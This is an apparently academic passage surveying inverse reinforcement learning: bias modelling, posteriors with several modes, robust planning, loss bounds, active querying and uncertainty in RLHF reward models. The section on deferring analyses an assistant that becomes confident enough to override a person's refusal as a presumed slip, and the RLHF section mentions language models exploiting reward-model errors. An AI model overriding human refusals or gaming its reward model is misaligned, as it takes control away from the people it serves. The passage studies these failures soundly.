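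Hong and colleagues have a bound for a wrong discount factor because they limit the size of the rewards, but the bound is very loose. With five actions, rewards up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it allows a divergence of 500.

Skalse and Abate also prove that an arbitrarily small change in a person's behaviour can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. This is partly because they measure error with a distance that ignores how strong a preference is. A person who values tea at 1.01 enters 51% of the time, and one who values it at 0.99 enters 49% of the time. Their rankings are opposite, so the distance between their reward functions is as large as possible, but mistaking one for the other would leave either person only 0.01 worse off per visit.

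### Evidence from real people

Skalse and Abate cite work by Orsini and colleagues that found observable differences between human demonstrations and those generated from the standard models of human choice.

Hong and colleagues tested their bound on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward parameter was the pad's position. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the pooled players, then mixed this imitation with a near-optimal player in varying proportions to make human models of varying accuracy. The error in the inferred pad position shrank as the model got closer to the imitation, and small errors in the model never caused large errors in the inferred reward.

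That is encouraging, but the test was easy. It had only one unknown, so a ridge could not arise, and the better models included more and more of the right answer, which no analyst would have. The more realistic human model also gave the smaller error in Hoegerman and Losey's study of robot corrections.

### Behaviour does not fix both the planner and the reward

If no fixed model is safe, the analyst could try to infer the model along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone is not enough to do this. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function $R$, and a planner $p$ that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases.

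1. Assume that the observer knows the person's policy and environment perfectly, so more data cannot help.
2. Any reward function then fits, because some planner ignores its input and always produces the observed policy. For whatever policy an assistant follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible.
3. Now prefer simple explanations, where simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Every pair generates the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a few extra instructions turn the policy into any of three absurd pairs, so these are nearly as simple as any explanation can be.
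4. A sensible account of the person is longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation.

Three absurd accounts fit a person who always enters the kitchen: they want nothing and enter regardless, they value doing whatever they in fact do, or they hate whatever they do and always choose what they hate most. Reversing both the preference and the way of choosing in a sensible account also produces one that fits. A tea lover who chooses well behaves exactly like a tea hater who chooses as badly as possible, and the second description is only slightly longer.

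Watching the person in a second environment resolved some ambiguity about their reward function when the planner was known. It doesn't help here, because the absurd planners can also fit the person's behavior there.

The fourth step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with examples, such as an irrelevant number that affects how much people will pay for chocolate more than how much they will pay for wine, and with the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. The reversed account doesn't depend on that step, but it does depend on what counts as "slightly longer". If each extra bit of program length halves the prior probability, ten extra bits make an explanation about a thousand times less probable, and the choice of programming language can easily add or remove ten bits. Their result still rules out simplicity as a reliable guide, since nobody has an independent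 reason to trust one language's ranking of explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People routinely judge what others want, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, because they specify what counts as choosing reasonably. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of a policy given a reward function is

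$$P(\pi|R) = \sum_p P(\pi|R,p)\,P(p)$$

which has no value until someone supplies $P(p)$. An analyst who uses the Boltzmann model with a fixed $\beta$ has supplied it by giving one planner probability 1.

Another reply tries to derive the planner from a principle by treating biases as the best use of limited thinking time. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that this seems extremely difficult in practice and assumes that people's goals are roughly evolution's goals. Asking people what they want adds new evidence, but someone has to decide how far to trust the answers, which can change with the order of the questions.

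### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried two such assumptions. Both versions assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. The first adds tasks in which the person's rewards are already known, so that a network can learn the planner first. The second assumes that the person is close to optimal, and first trains the planner on simulated optimal behaviour before fitting planner and rewards together.

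The experiments used 14-by-14 grids and 8,000 demonstrations from each of 12 simulated demonstrators, including procrastinators, short-sighted planners and overconfident ones. The table gives the reward that an optimal planner earns when it uses the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The last column shows how accurately the optimal demonstrator's actions were predicted in new grids with the same rewards but different wall positions.

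| Method | Reward, average of 12 demonstrators | Reward, optimal demonstrator | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimal choice | 67.0 | 87.3 | 61.3 |
| Assume Boltzmann choice | 79.7 | 73.9 | 59.8 |
| Learn planner from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 62.0 |
| Learn both, starting near optimal | 86.4 | 88.5 | 63.6 |
| Learn both, no such start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 72.4 |
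| Exact planner | 71.9 | 98.1 | 25.7 |

On average, learning the planner gave better results than assuming the wrong one. But the network was an imprecise planner, and replacing it with an exact one raised the result for an optimal demonstrator to 98.1%. For a demonstrator with Boltzmann noise, the exact planner recovered only 8.7%.

The fifth row matters most for the planner-reward problem. Without the near-optimal start, joint learning recovered 2.6% of the reward for each of the 12 demonstrators. Identical results for such different demonstrators suggest that the inferred rewards hardly depended on the behaviour, and that the planner had learned to reproduce the actions regardless of the rewards, which is the first of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd accounts.

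A person's bias can even make their rewards easier to infer, if the analyst knows what the bias is. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a rational person avoids a hole whatever the rewards are, so the choice reveals nothing about those rewards. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so the choice shows which reward is larger.

### Bounding the mistakes instead of modelling them

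*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses no probability model of mistakes. The analyst specifies only an upper limit on how much each demonstrator loses by choosing imperfectly, and keeps every reward function consistent with that limit. If several demonstrators share one reward function, the analyst keeps the reward functions that satisfy all the limits.

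In the kitchen, someone who enters 90% of the time loses an average of $0.9(1-t)$ an evening if the value of tea, $t$, is below 1, and $0.1(t-1)$ if it is above 1. If this average loss is at most 0.9, $t$ can be anywhere from 0 to 10. If a housemate with the same tastes enters only 10% of the time and loses at most 0.2 on average, $t$ must be between −1 and 1.22. Both limits together restrict $t$ to between 0 and 1.22. This range includes the true value of 0, to which the Boltzmann posterior had given almost no probability.

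Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators can only shrink the set, and that with enough variety among them it can narrow toward the right reward functions even if nobody chooses well. They also construct cases in which a likelihood method with a fixed $\beta$ for each demonstrator has a constant error, while the bound on their own method's error becomes arbitrarily small. Likelihood methods tend to give high rewards to whatever people do often, which is the mistake in the habit example.

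The limits have to come from outside the data, so they are normative assumptions too. If the analyst had assumed the first person's loss was at most 0.5, the range would have started at 0.44 and excluded the true value. The method also produces a set of values without assigning probabilities to them.

### A more realistic model can be harder to sample

Allowing for an unknown bias can turn a posterior with one mode into one with two. Suppose a red tin holds tea and a blue tin holds coffee, and the person picks the red tin in all 20 choices. The two drinks have the same normal priors as before, and $\beta = 5$. If the person knows which tin is which, the posterior has a single mode, where they prefer tea.

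Now suppose they might have the tins mixed up. Let $m$ be the probability they give to the red tin holding tea, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. To them, the red tin is worth $mt + (1-m)c$ and the blue one $(1-m)t + mc$, so the difference is

$$(2m-1)(t-c)$$

This difference is positive if the person prefers tea and knows which tin is which, or if they prefer coffee and have the tins mixed up. To get from one explanation to the other, a chain must pass through a point where the difference is zero and the person picks at random. By direct calculation, the density there is about 900,000 times lower than at the peaks, and every further pick of the red tin halves it again. The chains could all start with $m$ near 1, which seems sensible, and all indicate that the person prefers tea, even though the posterior probability of that is one half.

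The two modes are a version of Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair, with a mistaken belief in place of perverse planning. An unknown $\beta$ that may be negative has the same effect, as the earlier example with tea alone showed. Searching one policy at a time also no longer covers every mode, because the argument for one mode per policy assumed a known model of choice.

An analyst who recognises the symmetry can easily fix the problem by having the sampler occasionally propose a move that swaps the values of tea and coffee and replaces $m$ with $1-m$, which leaves the likelihood unchanged. For biases without such a symmetry, the analyst would need tempering or widely spread starting points.

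Once the chain can cross, the answer depends entirely on the analyst's prior on $m$. If 95% of people know their tins and the rest have them the wrong way round, the probability that this person prefers tea is about 95%, whether we observe 20 picks or 2,000. Fixing $m$ at 1 makes the sampling easy but hides that assumption.

### Predicting choices and comparing models

The most obvious test of a human model is to hold back some of the person's choices and see how well the model predicts them. This can expose a bad model. For example, Alice's nine days would contradict any model that predicted she would start on the first day or never. But the test won't detect the habit if the held-back choices are more evenings in the same hallway, because the Boltzmann model with $t = 1.44$ correctly predicts that the person enters on 90% of them.

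Comparing rival models directly has the same weakness. The usual method computes the probability each model gives to the data, averaged over its prior. One rival to the Boltzmann model is a pure habit model, in which the person enters at a fixed rate whatever tea is worth, and every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. After 100 evenings with 90 entries, the data are about 3 times as probable under the habit model. After 10,000 evenings at the same rate, the ratio is still about 3, because both models fit equally well and only their priors differ.

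The comparison still shows how much the conclusion depends on the model. If the two models have equal prior probability, the habit model has a posterior probability of 0.74, and under that model the data give no information about the worth of tea. The 90% interval for the worth of tea is 1.34 to 1.57 under the Boltzmann model alone, but about −3 to 3 when averaged over both models.

Good prediction in new situations isn't enough to validate the assumed model either. In Shah and colleagues' grid experiments, the method that predicted the optimal demonstrator best, at 72.4%, recovered almost none of the reward, while the one that recovered 98.1% of the reward predicted worst. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time, and a model that accounts for the goal but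 makes a few small errors could easily do worse.

One suggestion is to focus testing on the predictions most closely tied to the reward. In the kitchen, the analyst might wait for a cold spell that raises the penalty for entering from 1 to 2. The Boltzmann model then predicts that the person will enter about 6% of the time, while the habit model predicts 90%, so a single entry favours the habit model by roughly 14 to 1. But an analyst with a wide prior might let $\beta$ vary. With $\beta = 0.1$ and tea worth 23, the Boltzmann model predicts entry 90% of the time in ordinary weather and 89% in the cold. It then fits every evening so far, but its estimate of what tea is worth is far worse.

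A better test is to observe the person on an evening when they know the tin is empty. Entering then has a negative net reward, so no positive $\beta$ can make it more likely than not. If the person still goes in nine times out of ten, they are going in for some reason other than the tea.

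## Using the posterior to act for a person

If the model of human choice is right, how much a missed mode matters depends on the decision an assistant has to make from the samples.

In the tea and coffee example, the assistant could bring the person a drink. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat each mode as a single point at its peak. With probability 1/2 the person values tea at 1.95 and coffee at −1.56, and with probability 1/2 these values are swapped.

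| What the assistant does | Average worth, samples from the tea peak only | Average worth, both peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Serve tea unasked | 1.95 | 0.20 |
| Serve nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ask which drink, then serve it | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Offer tea and accept a refusal | 1.95 | 0.98 |

When the samples include both peaks, asking first is worth about 1.75 more than serving tea unasked, so the assistant should ask unless the question is very annoying. If the samples come only from the tea peak, asking adds nothing, so even slight annoyance is enough reason not to ask.

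Treating the modes as points overstates the value of serving tea unasked. Over the full posterior, tea is worth about 2.3 around one mode and −2.7 around the other, because the person's refusals of the tray don't limit how much they might dislike the second drink. Serving tea unasked is then worth about −0.17, slightly worse than doing nothing.

### Planning for the average

An assistant that cannot ask usually follows the policy with the highest average return over the posterior:

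$$\pi^A = \arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{R|D}\Big[\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big]$$

In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) use this rule and calculate the return in a specified target environment, which may differ from the one where the person gave demonstrations. Because a return is a sum of rewards, the assistant can average the sampled reward functions and plan once for that average instead of planning separately for every sample.

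The posterior mean describes the tea and coffee drinker badly, but it is still the right input for choosing among fixed policies. However, a planner that keeps only the mean assigns each drink a value of 0.20 and discards the uncertainty that would give it a reason to ask the person, even if the samples are perfect.

The rule is optimal only for the distribution that the samples represent. On the 100 grids described earlier, it worked well with ValueWalk's samples and badly with AVRIL's. When the samples miss a mode, the error in an action's estimated worth is the missing probability times the difference in the action's worth between the modes. For unasked tea, the missing probability is one half and the difference is 3.51, so the error is about 1.76.

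### Planning for the bad cases

A cautious assistant might plan for the worst reward function that fits the data. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) object in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* that this leads to absurd behaviour, such as a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. They prefer to plan for the average over a small share of bad cases.

Let $X$ be the return of a policy under a reward function drawn from the posterior. The value at risk at level $\alpha$, usually between 0.9 and 1, is the return that the policy reaches or exceeds with probability at least $\alpha$:

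$$\text{VaR}_\alpha[X] = \sup\{x : P(X \ge x) \ge \alpha\}$$

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst $1-\alpha$ of cases. A definition that also works for a finite set of samples is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \max_\sigma\left(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\ \sigma - X)\big]\right)$$

Suppose the analyst knows that most people prefer tea, so the coffee peak holds only 4% of the posterior. Serving tea unasked is then worth 1.81 on average. Its value at risk at the 95% level is 1.95, because the person welcomes tea in 96% of cases. That figure would be the same if they hated tea a hundred times as much in the other 4%. The CVaR is −0.86, the average over the worst 5% of cases, which are the 4% in which the person dislikes tea and 1% in which they like it.

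If the sampler misses the coffee peak, the average rises only from 1.81 to 1.95, but the CVaR rises from −0.86 to 1.95. Cautious planning therefore needs better sampling than ordinary planning, because it depends on the small peaks that are easiest to miss.

Brown and colleagues maximise a mixture of the two measures:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb E[X] + (1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha[X]$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how much the average counts. The method represents a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's return is linear in those frequencies, so finding the best policy for a given set of samples is a linear programme, which can be solved in polynomial time. Maximising the value at risk instead is NP-hard.

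The linear programme can produce randomised policies, which gives an odd result when the two peaks are equally likely. Tossing a coin between tea and coffee has an average return of 0.20 whichever drink the person likes, so its CVaR is also 0.20, and it beats both serving tea and serving nothing. The person still gets a drink they dislike half the time, but CVaR does not reflect this because it is calculated after averaging over the coin toss.

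A linear programme needs a finite set of states and known transition probabilities. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, remove both requirements by improving the policy in small steps. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. Run the current policy and record some trajectories.
2. Score the same trajectories under every sampled reward function, which gives an estimated return for each.
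3. Try each of those returns as $\sigma$ and keep the one that maximises the CVaR formula.
4. Adjust the policy to raise its average return, and also its return under the samples at or below $\sigma$.

Scoring takes extra computation but no extra experience in the environment. Javed and colleagues report that the method beat leading imitation methods when demonstrations were ambiguous. However, they inferred their posterior from comparisons between trajectories, which are the kind of data least likely to produce separate modes.

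Both algorithms guard only against reward functions that appear in their samples. With 1,000 samples and $\alpha = 0.95$, the worst 50 determine the CVaR. If all 1,000 come from the tea peak, the worst 50 are reward functions that assign tea a slightly lower reward than the others do.

### Bounding the loss

Before using a policy, an analyst may want a limit on how much it could lose. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* measures the loss of a policy $\pi$ under a reward function $R$ as

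$$Z = V^*_R - V^\pi_R$$

which is the return of the best policy for $R$ minus the return of $\pi$. The method draws $N$ reward functions from the posterior, calculates the loss under each, and sorts the losses from smallest to largest. To bound the loss at level $\alpha$ with confidence $1-\delta$, it reports the loss in position

$$k = \left\lceil N\alpha + z_{1-\delta}\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)} - \tfrac12 \right\rceil$$

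where $z_{1-\delta}$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The grid experiments ran a chain for 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every twentieth, which leaves 495 samples. For $\alpha = 0.95$ the reported loss is then the 478th, a little above the 95% point at about the 470th, to allow for the luck of the draw.

The main test used 200 random nine-by-nine grids with perfect demonstrations. The average gap between the bound and the true loss was 0.94 after one demonstration, 0.25 after five and 0.13 after nine. For an older bound, which did not use a posterior, the gaps were 142.59, 63.77 and 47.53. Rewards on these grids differ by at most 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, so no policy can lose more than 10, and the older bound gives no information with so few demonstrations. It would need 23,146 demonstrations to match the new bound's average gap after a single demonstration.

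The new bound exceeded the true loss in 98% of cases. That is good evidence about the sampler as well as the formula, because the comparison uses the rewards that generated the demonstrations. A chain that often missed important modes would have produced more bounds that were too low. (Bounds often were too low when the demonstrator acted at random a fifth of the time and the analyst assumed near-perfect choice.)

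A simulated driving task shows why the posterior helps. From one demonstration of safe driving, the method had to rank three policies.

| Policy | Collisions | Bound from the posterior | Worst-case bound without a posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

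The worst-case bound ranks the safe driver last, because that driver's choice of lanes differs most from the demonstration. The posterior gives little weight to reward functions that depend only on lanes, and it ranks all three drivers correctly.

The stated confidence assumes independent draws from the exact posterior, so it accounts only for error from having too few draws. Suppose an assistant serves tea without asking. The loss is 0 if the person prefers tea and 3.51 if they prefer coffee. If the posterior has equal peaks for the two preferences, the correct bound on the loss at the 95% level is 3.51. But if every sample comes from the tea peak, the computed bound is 0 at any confidence level, however many draws are taken.

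### Choosing what to ask

The same losses can guide the choice of the next demonstration. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the loss separately for each state where the person could start, using the policy $\pi$ that is best for the most probable reward function. They ask about the state

$$s^* = \arg\max_s\ \text{VaR}_\alpha\big[V^*_R(s) - V^\pi_R(s)\big]$$

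where the value at risk is now the upper $\alpha$ point, because a large loss is bad. The robot stops asking when even the largest of these values is below a tolerance $\varepsilon$. In a grid where few states were informative, choosing states at random took on average 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst loss below 0.01. The method is also fast. In a related test where the person criticised the robot's own trajectories, each question took 0.01 seconds to choose, compared with 866 seconds for a method based on information gain, although the slower method learned more from each question.

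The state with the largest possible loss is not always the best one to ask about. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two choices in a row. At the first choice, one action earns 2 and the other loses 2. At the second, one earns 10 and the other loses 10. The robot doesn't know which action is right at either choice. The possible loss from the first state is larger because it includes a later mistake at the second, so a robot that asks where the possible loss is largest will ask about the first choice. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and an equal chance of starting in either state, that question lowers the expected loss from 10.5 to 9.5, while asking about the second choice would lower it to 1.

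Their own method aims for a policy that is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that

$$P_{R|D}\big[V^*_R - V^\pi_R \ge \varepsilon\big] \le \delta$$

It labels each of the policy's choices as correct, nearly correct or wrong compared with each alternative, and asks for the demonstration expected to give the most information about these labels. They prove that while no policy meets the PAC condition, some question always yields at least a fixed amount of information. The initial uncertainty is finite, so the questions must come to an end. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the expected number is at most

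$$\frac{4\log 3\; A^3 (A-1)^4 S^2}{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\big)^2}$$

For 100 states, five actions, $\beta = 4$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, this limit is about nine trillion questions. On average over 16 random ten-by-ten grids with those settings, a version of the method that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the condition by the 50th question, with no true loss remaining. Bajgar and colleagues do not claim that the limit is tight. It is useful because it shows that the method cannot get stuck, as an earlier one did when it kept asking about a jail cell where every action had the same effect.

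The theorem concerns the posterior itself, but the program has only samples, from chains of 200 to 1,000 steps after a short warm-up. If they all come from the tea peak, serving tea is correct in every sample, and the PAC condition appears to hold for any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, even though the true probability of a large loss is one half. The estimated information from watching the person choose between the drinks is then zero, when it should be $\log 2$, or 0.69. The theorem rules out asking useless questions forever, but here the assistant stops before asking the one useful question.

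Bajgar and colleagues rerun the sampler from scratch after every question, which may give some accidental protection. If each run began at a fresh random point, about half would end at the coffee peak, and the recommended drink would keep changing between runs. An analyst could notice these changes, but a stopping rule that uses only the latest run would not detect them.

### When a missed mode does no harm

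Uncertainty about a person's reward function is not worth resolving when the same action is best under every plausible reward function. The assistant can take that action without knowing which function is true, and it would choose the same action even if its sampler had missed some of the plausible ones.

For example, showing the person to the kitchen, where they will pick their own drink, is worth 0.95 at either peak. If someone offers the tray, declining on the person's behalf is right at either peak, because accepting would be worth −1.11. An assistant with only these two jobs could draw all its samples from one peak and never make a mistake.

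The agreement is specific to the kitchen, though. Suppose the person moves to an office with tea in a room on the left and coffee in a room on the right, and entering either still has a penalty of 1. Going left is worth 0.95 to a tea lover and −2.56 to a coffee lover, an average of −0.81, so it would be better to stay put. An assistant with samples only from the tea peak would confidently lead the person left. Years of good service in the old kitchen would not have tested whether the person was a tea lover or a coffee lover.

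Efficient questioning makes this more likely. Asking only about choices that affect the current policy leaves other rewards unknown, and the best policy in a new environment may depend on them. On the ten-by-ten grids, the questions that produced the best policy differed from those that a method for learning the rewards themselves would have selected.

Brown and colleagues describe a person who shows a robot where to put a vase by placing it in the centre of a table. The person may want it in the centre, above a particular cup, or anywhere on the table. Each explanation fits the demonstration, and the robot can copy it safely until somebody moves the cup. In their experiment, the robot considered 50 random rearrangements of the table and asked about the one where its placement could be furthest wrong. This reduced errors faster than asking random questions, and it is a sensible precaution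 for any assistant that will work in more than one place. However, the method only compares explanations sampled from the posterior.

### Deferring to the person

An assistant that is unsure has a reason to let the person overrule it. Let $U$ be the worth of an action the assistant proposes, and suppose the person knows $U$ and refuses whenever it is negative. Compared with acting or doing nothing on its own judgement, the assistant gains

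$$\mathbb E[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb E[U],0)$$

by deferring. For an offer of tea with both peaks in the samples, this is 0.98 − 0.20, or 0.78. It is zero if $U$ has the same sign in every sample.

When the gain from deferring is zero, a small chance of human error can make deferring look worse than acting alone. Suppose the person gives the wrong answer to an offer 5% of the time. With both peaks, deferring is worth 0.89 and acting alone 0.20, so the assistant should still defer. With the tea peak only, deferring appears to be worth 1.85 and acting alone 1.95, so the assistant should serve the tea whatever the person says. In the extreme case, the assistant never defers, like the robot in the opening section's off-switch model.

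Better sampling would restore the reason to defer in this example, but it does not guarantee deference in general. Suppose the person once picks tea over coffee in plain view, which moves the odds that they prefer tea to about 40 million to one. A coffee lover refuses tea 95% of the time and a tea lover 5%, so if the person later refuses an offer of tea, an assistant with a perfect posterior divides those odds by 19. The odds are still about two million to one, so the assistant concludes that the refusal was a slip.

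Overriding a person's refusal leaves nobody worse off if the model is right. But the model may be wrong, for example because it treats tea the person chose for a guest as evidence of their own taste. The assistant then overrides a sincere refusal even though it calculated the posterior correctly. The posterior includes only the uncertainty that the model allows for, and this shrinks as observations accumulate. An assistant therefore needs a separate rule if it is to accept refusals after it has become confident.

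### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models infer rewards from people on a far larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from those comparisons to score answers. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Most reward models give each answer a single score with no measure of uncertainty, and the language model can learn to exploit their errors.

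Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, propose keeping a distribution $p(r)$ over the score of each answer. They then imagine an adversary who may replace $p$ with a worse distribution $q$, but pays a price $\eta$ for each unit of divergence:

$$\tilde r = \min_q\big\{\mathbb E_q[r] + \eta\, D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big\} = -\eta\log \mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\eta}\big]$$

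(They write $\beta$ for $\eta$, but it is unrelated to the rationality coefficient.) The formula gives the average score when $\eta$ is very large and the lowest plausible score when $\eta$ is close to zero. If $p$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula gives $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\eta)$. Developers were already using versions of all these rules with ensembles, groups of separately trained reward models.

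Hahami and colleagues illustrate the formula with ten reward models, eight of which rate an answer highly while two rate it poorly. With invented scores of 1 from the eight and −1 from the two, the average is 0.6. At $\eta = 0.1$ the exact formula gives −0.84, close to the lower score. The Gaussian version gives about −3, far below any of the ten scores. They still recommend the Gaussian version as the default for small ensembles, which have too few models to show the shape of the distribution.

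The paper is theoretical and stresses that the penalty helps only if the variance tracks real uncertainty. One obstacle is that comparisons are usually recorded without confidence, so a preference held with 51% confidence gets the same label as one held with 99%. The paper recommends recording the confidence and training on it. It also takes the practical success of the Gaussian rule as a sign that real ensembles have roughly one peak, but this is weak evidence, for the same reason that agreement between a few chains is.

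Experiments on calibration mostly use smaller problems. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) fits a single Gaussian over 200 directions in the parameter space of a small neural network and updates it after each comparison. On 12 simulated control tasks with 60 comparisons each, the method predicted preferences at least as well as four alternatives, including a five-model ensemble, and trained about five times as fast as the ensemble. In a calibration test on one task, its predicted probabilities were closest to the observed frequencies, though the ensemble did better on a second measure. Policies trained on the inferred rewards performed about equally well with every method, which is less surprising given that the training used only the average predicted reward and ignored the uncertainty.

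When Zhou and Biyik used comparisons from many human annotators, none of the five methods predicted them well. They attribute this to annotators wanting different things, which a single Gaussian cannot represent. They also say it is unclear whether their approach would work for reward models as large as language models.

Only part of the problem with tea and coffee applies to these systems. A Bayesian version of a reward model's last layer, with a Gaussian prior, meets the conditions given earlier for a posterior with one peak, so there are no other modes to miss, but the features may still be badly chosen. If training also changes the features, a single peak is no longer guaranteed. Comparisons from people with different tastes are a separate problem. If half the annotators like short answers and half like long ones, a single score may favour a medium length that suits neither group.

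A missed mode also does more harm in language model training than it did in the kitchen. The assistant there had a handful of actions, and the missing account made one of them look better than it was. A language model can produce vastly more answers, and training searches among them for the ones that score highest. If every reward model in an ensemble lacks the account of human preferences that would have given an answer a low score, their scores agree, the penalty for uncertainty is close to zero, and nothing steers the search away from that answer.
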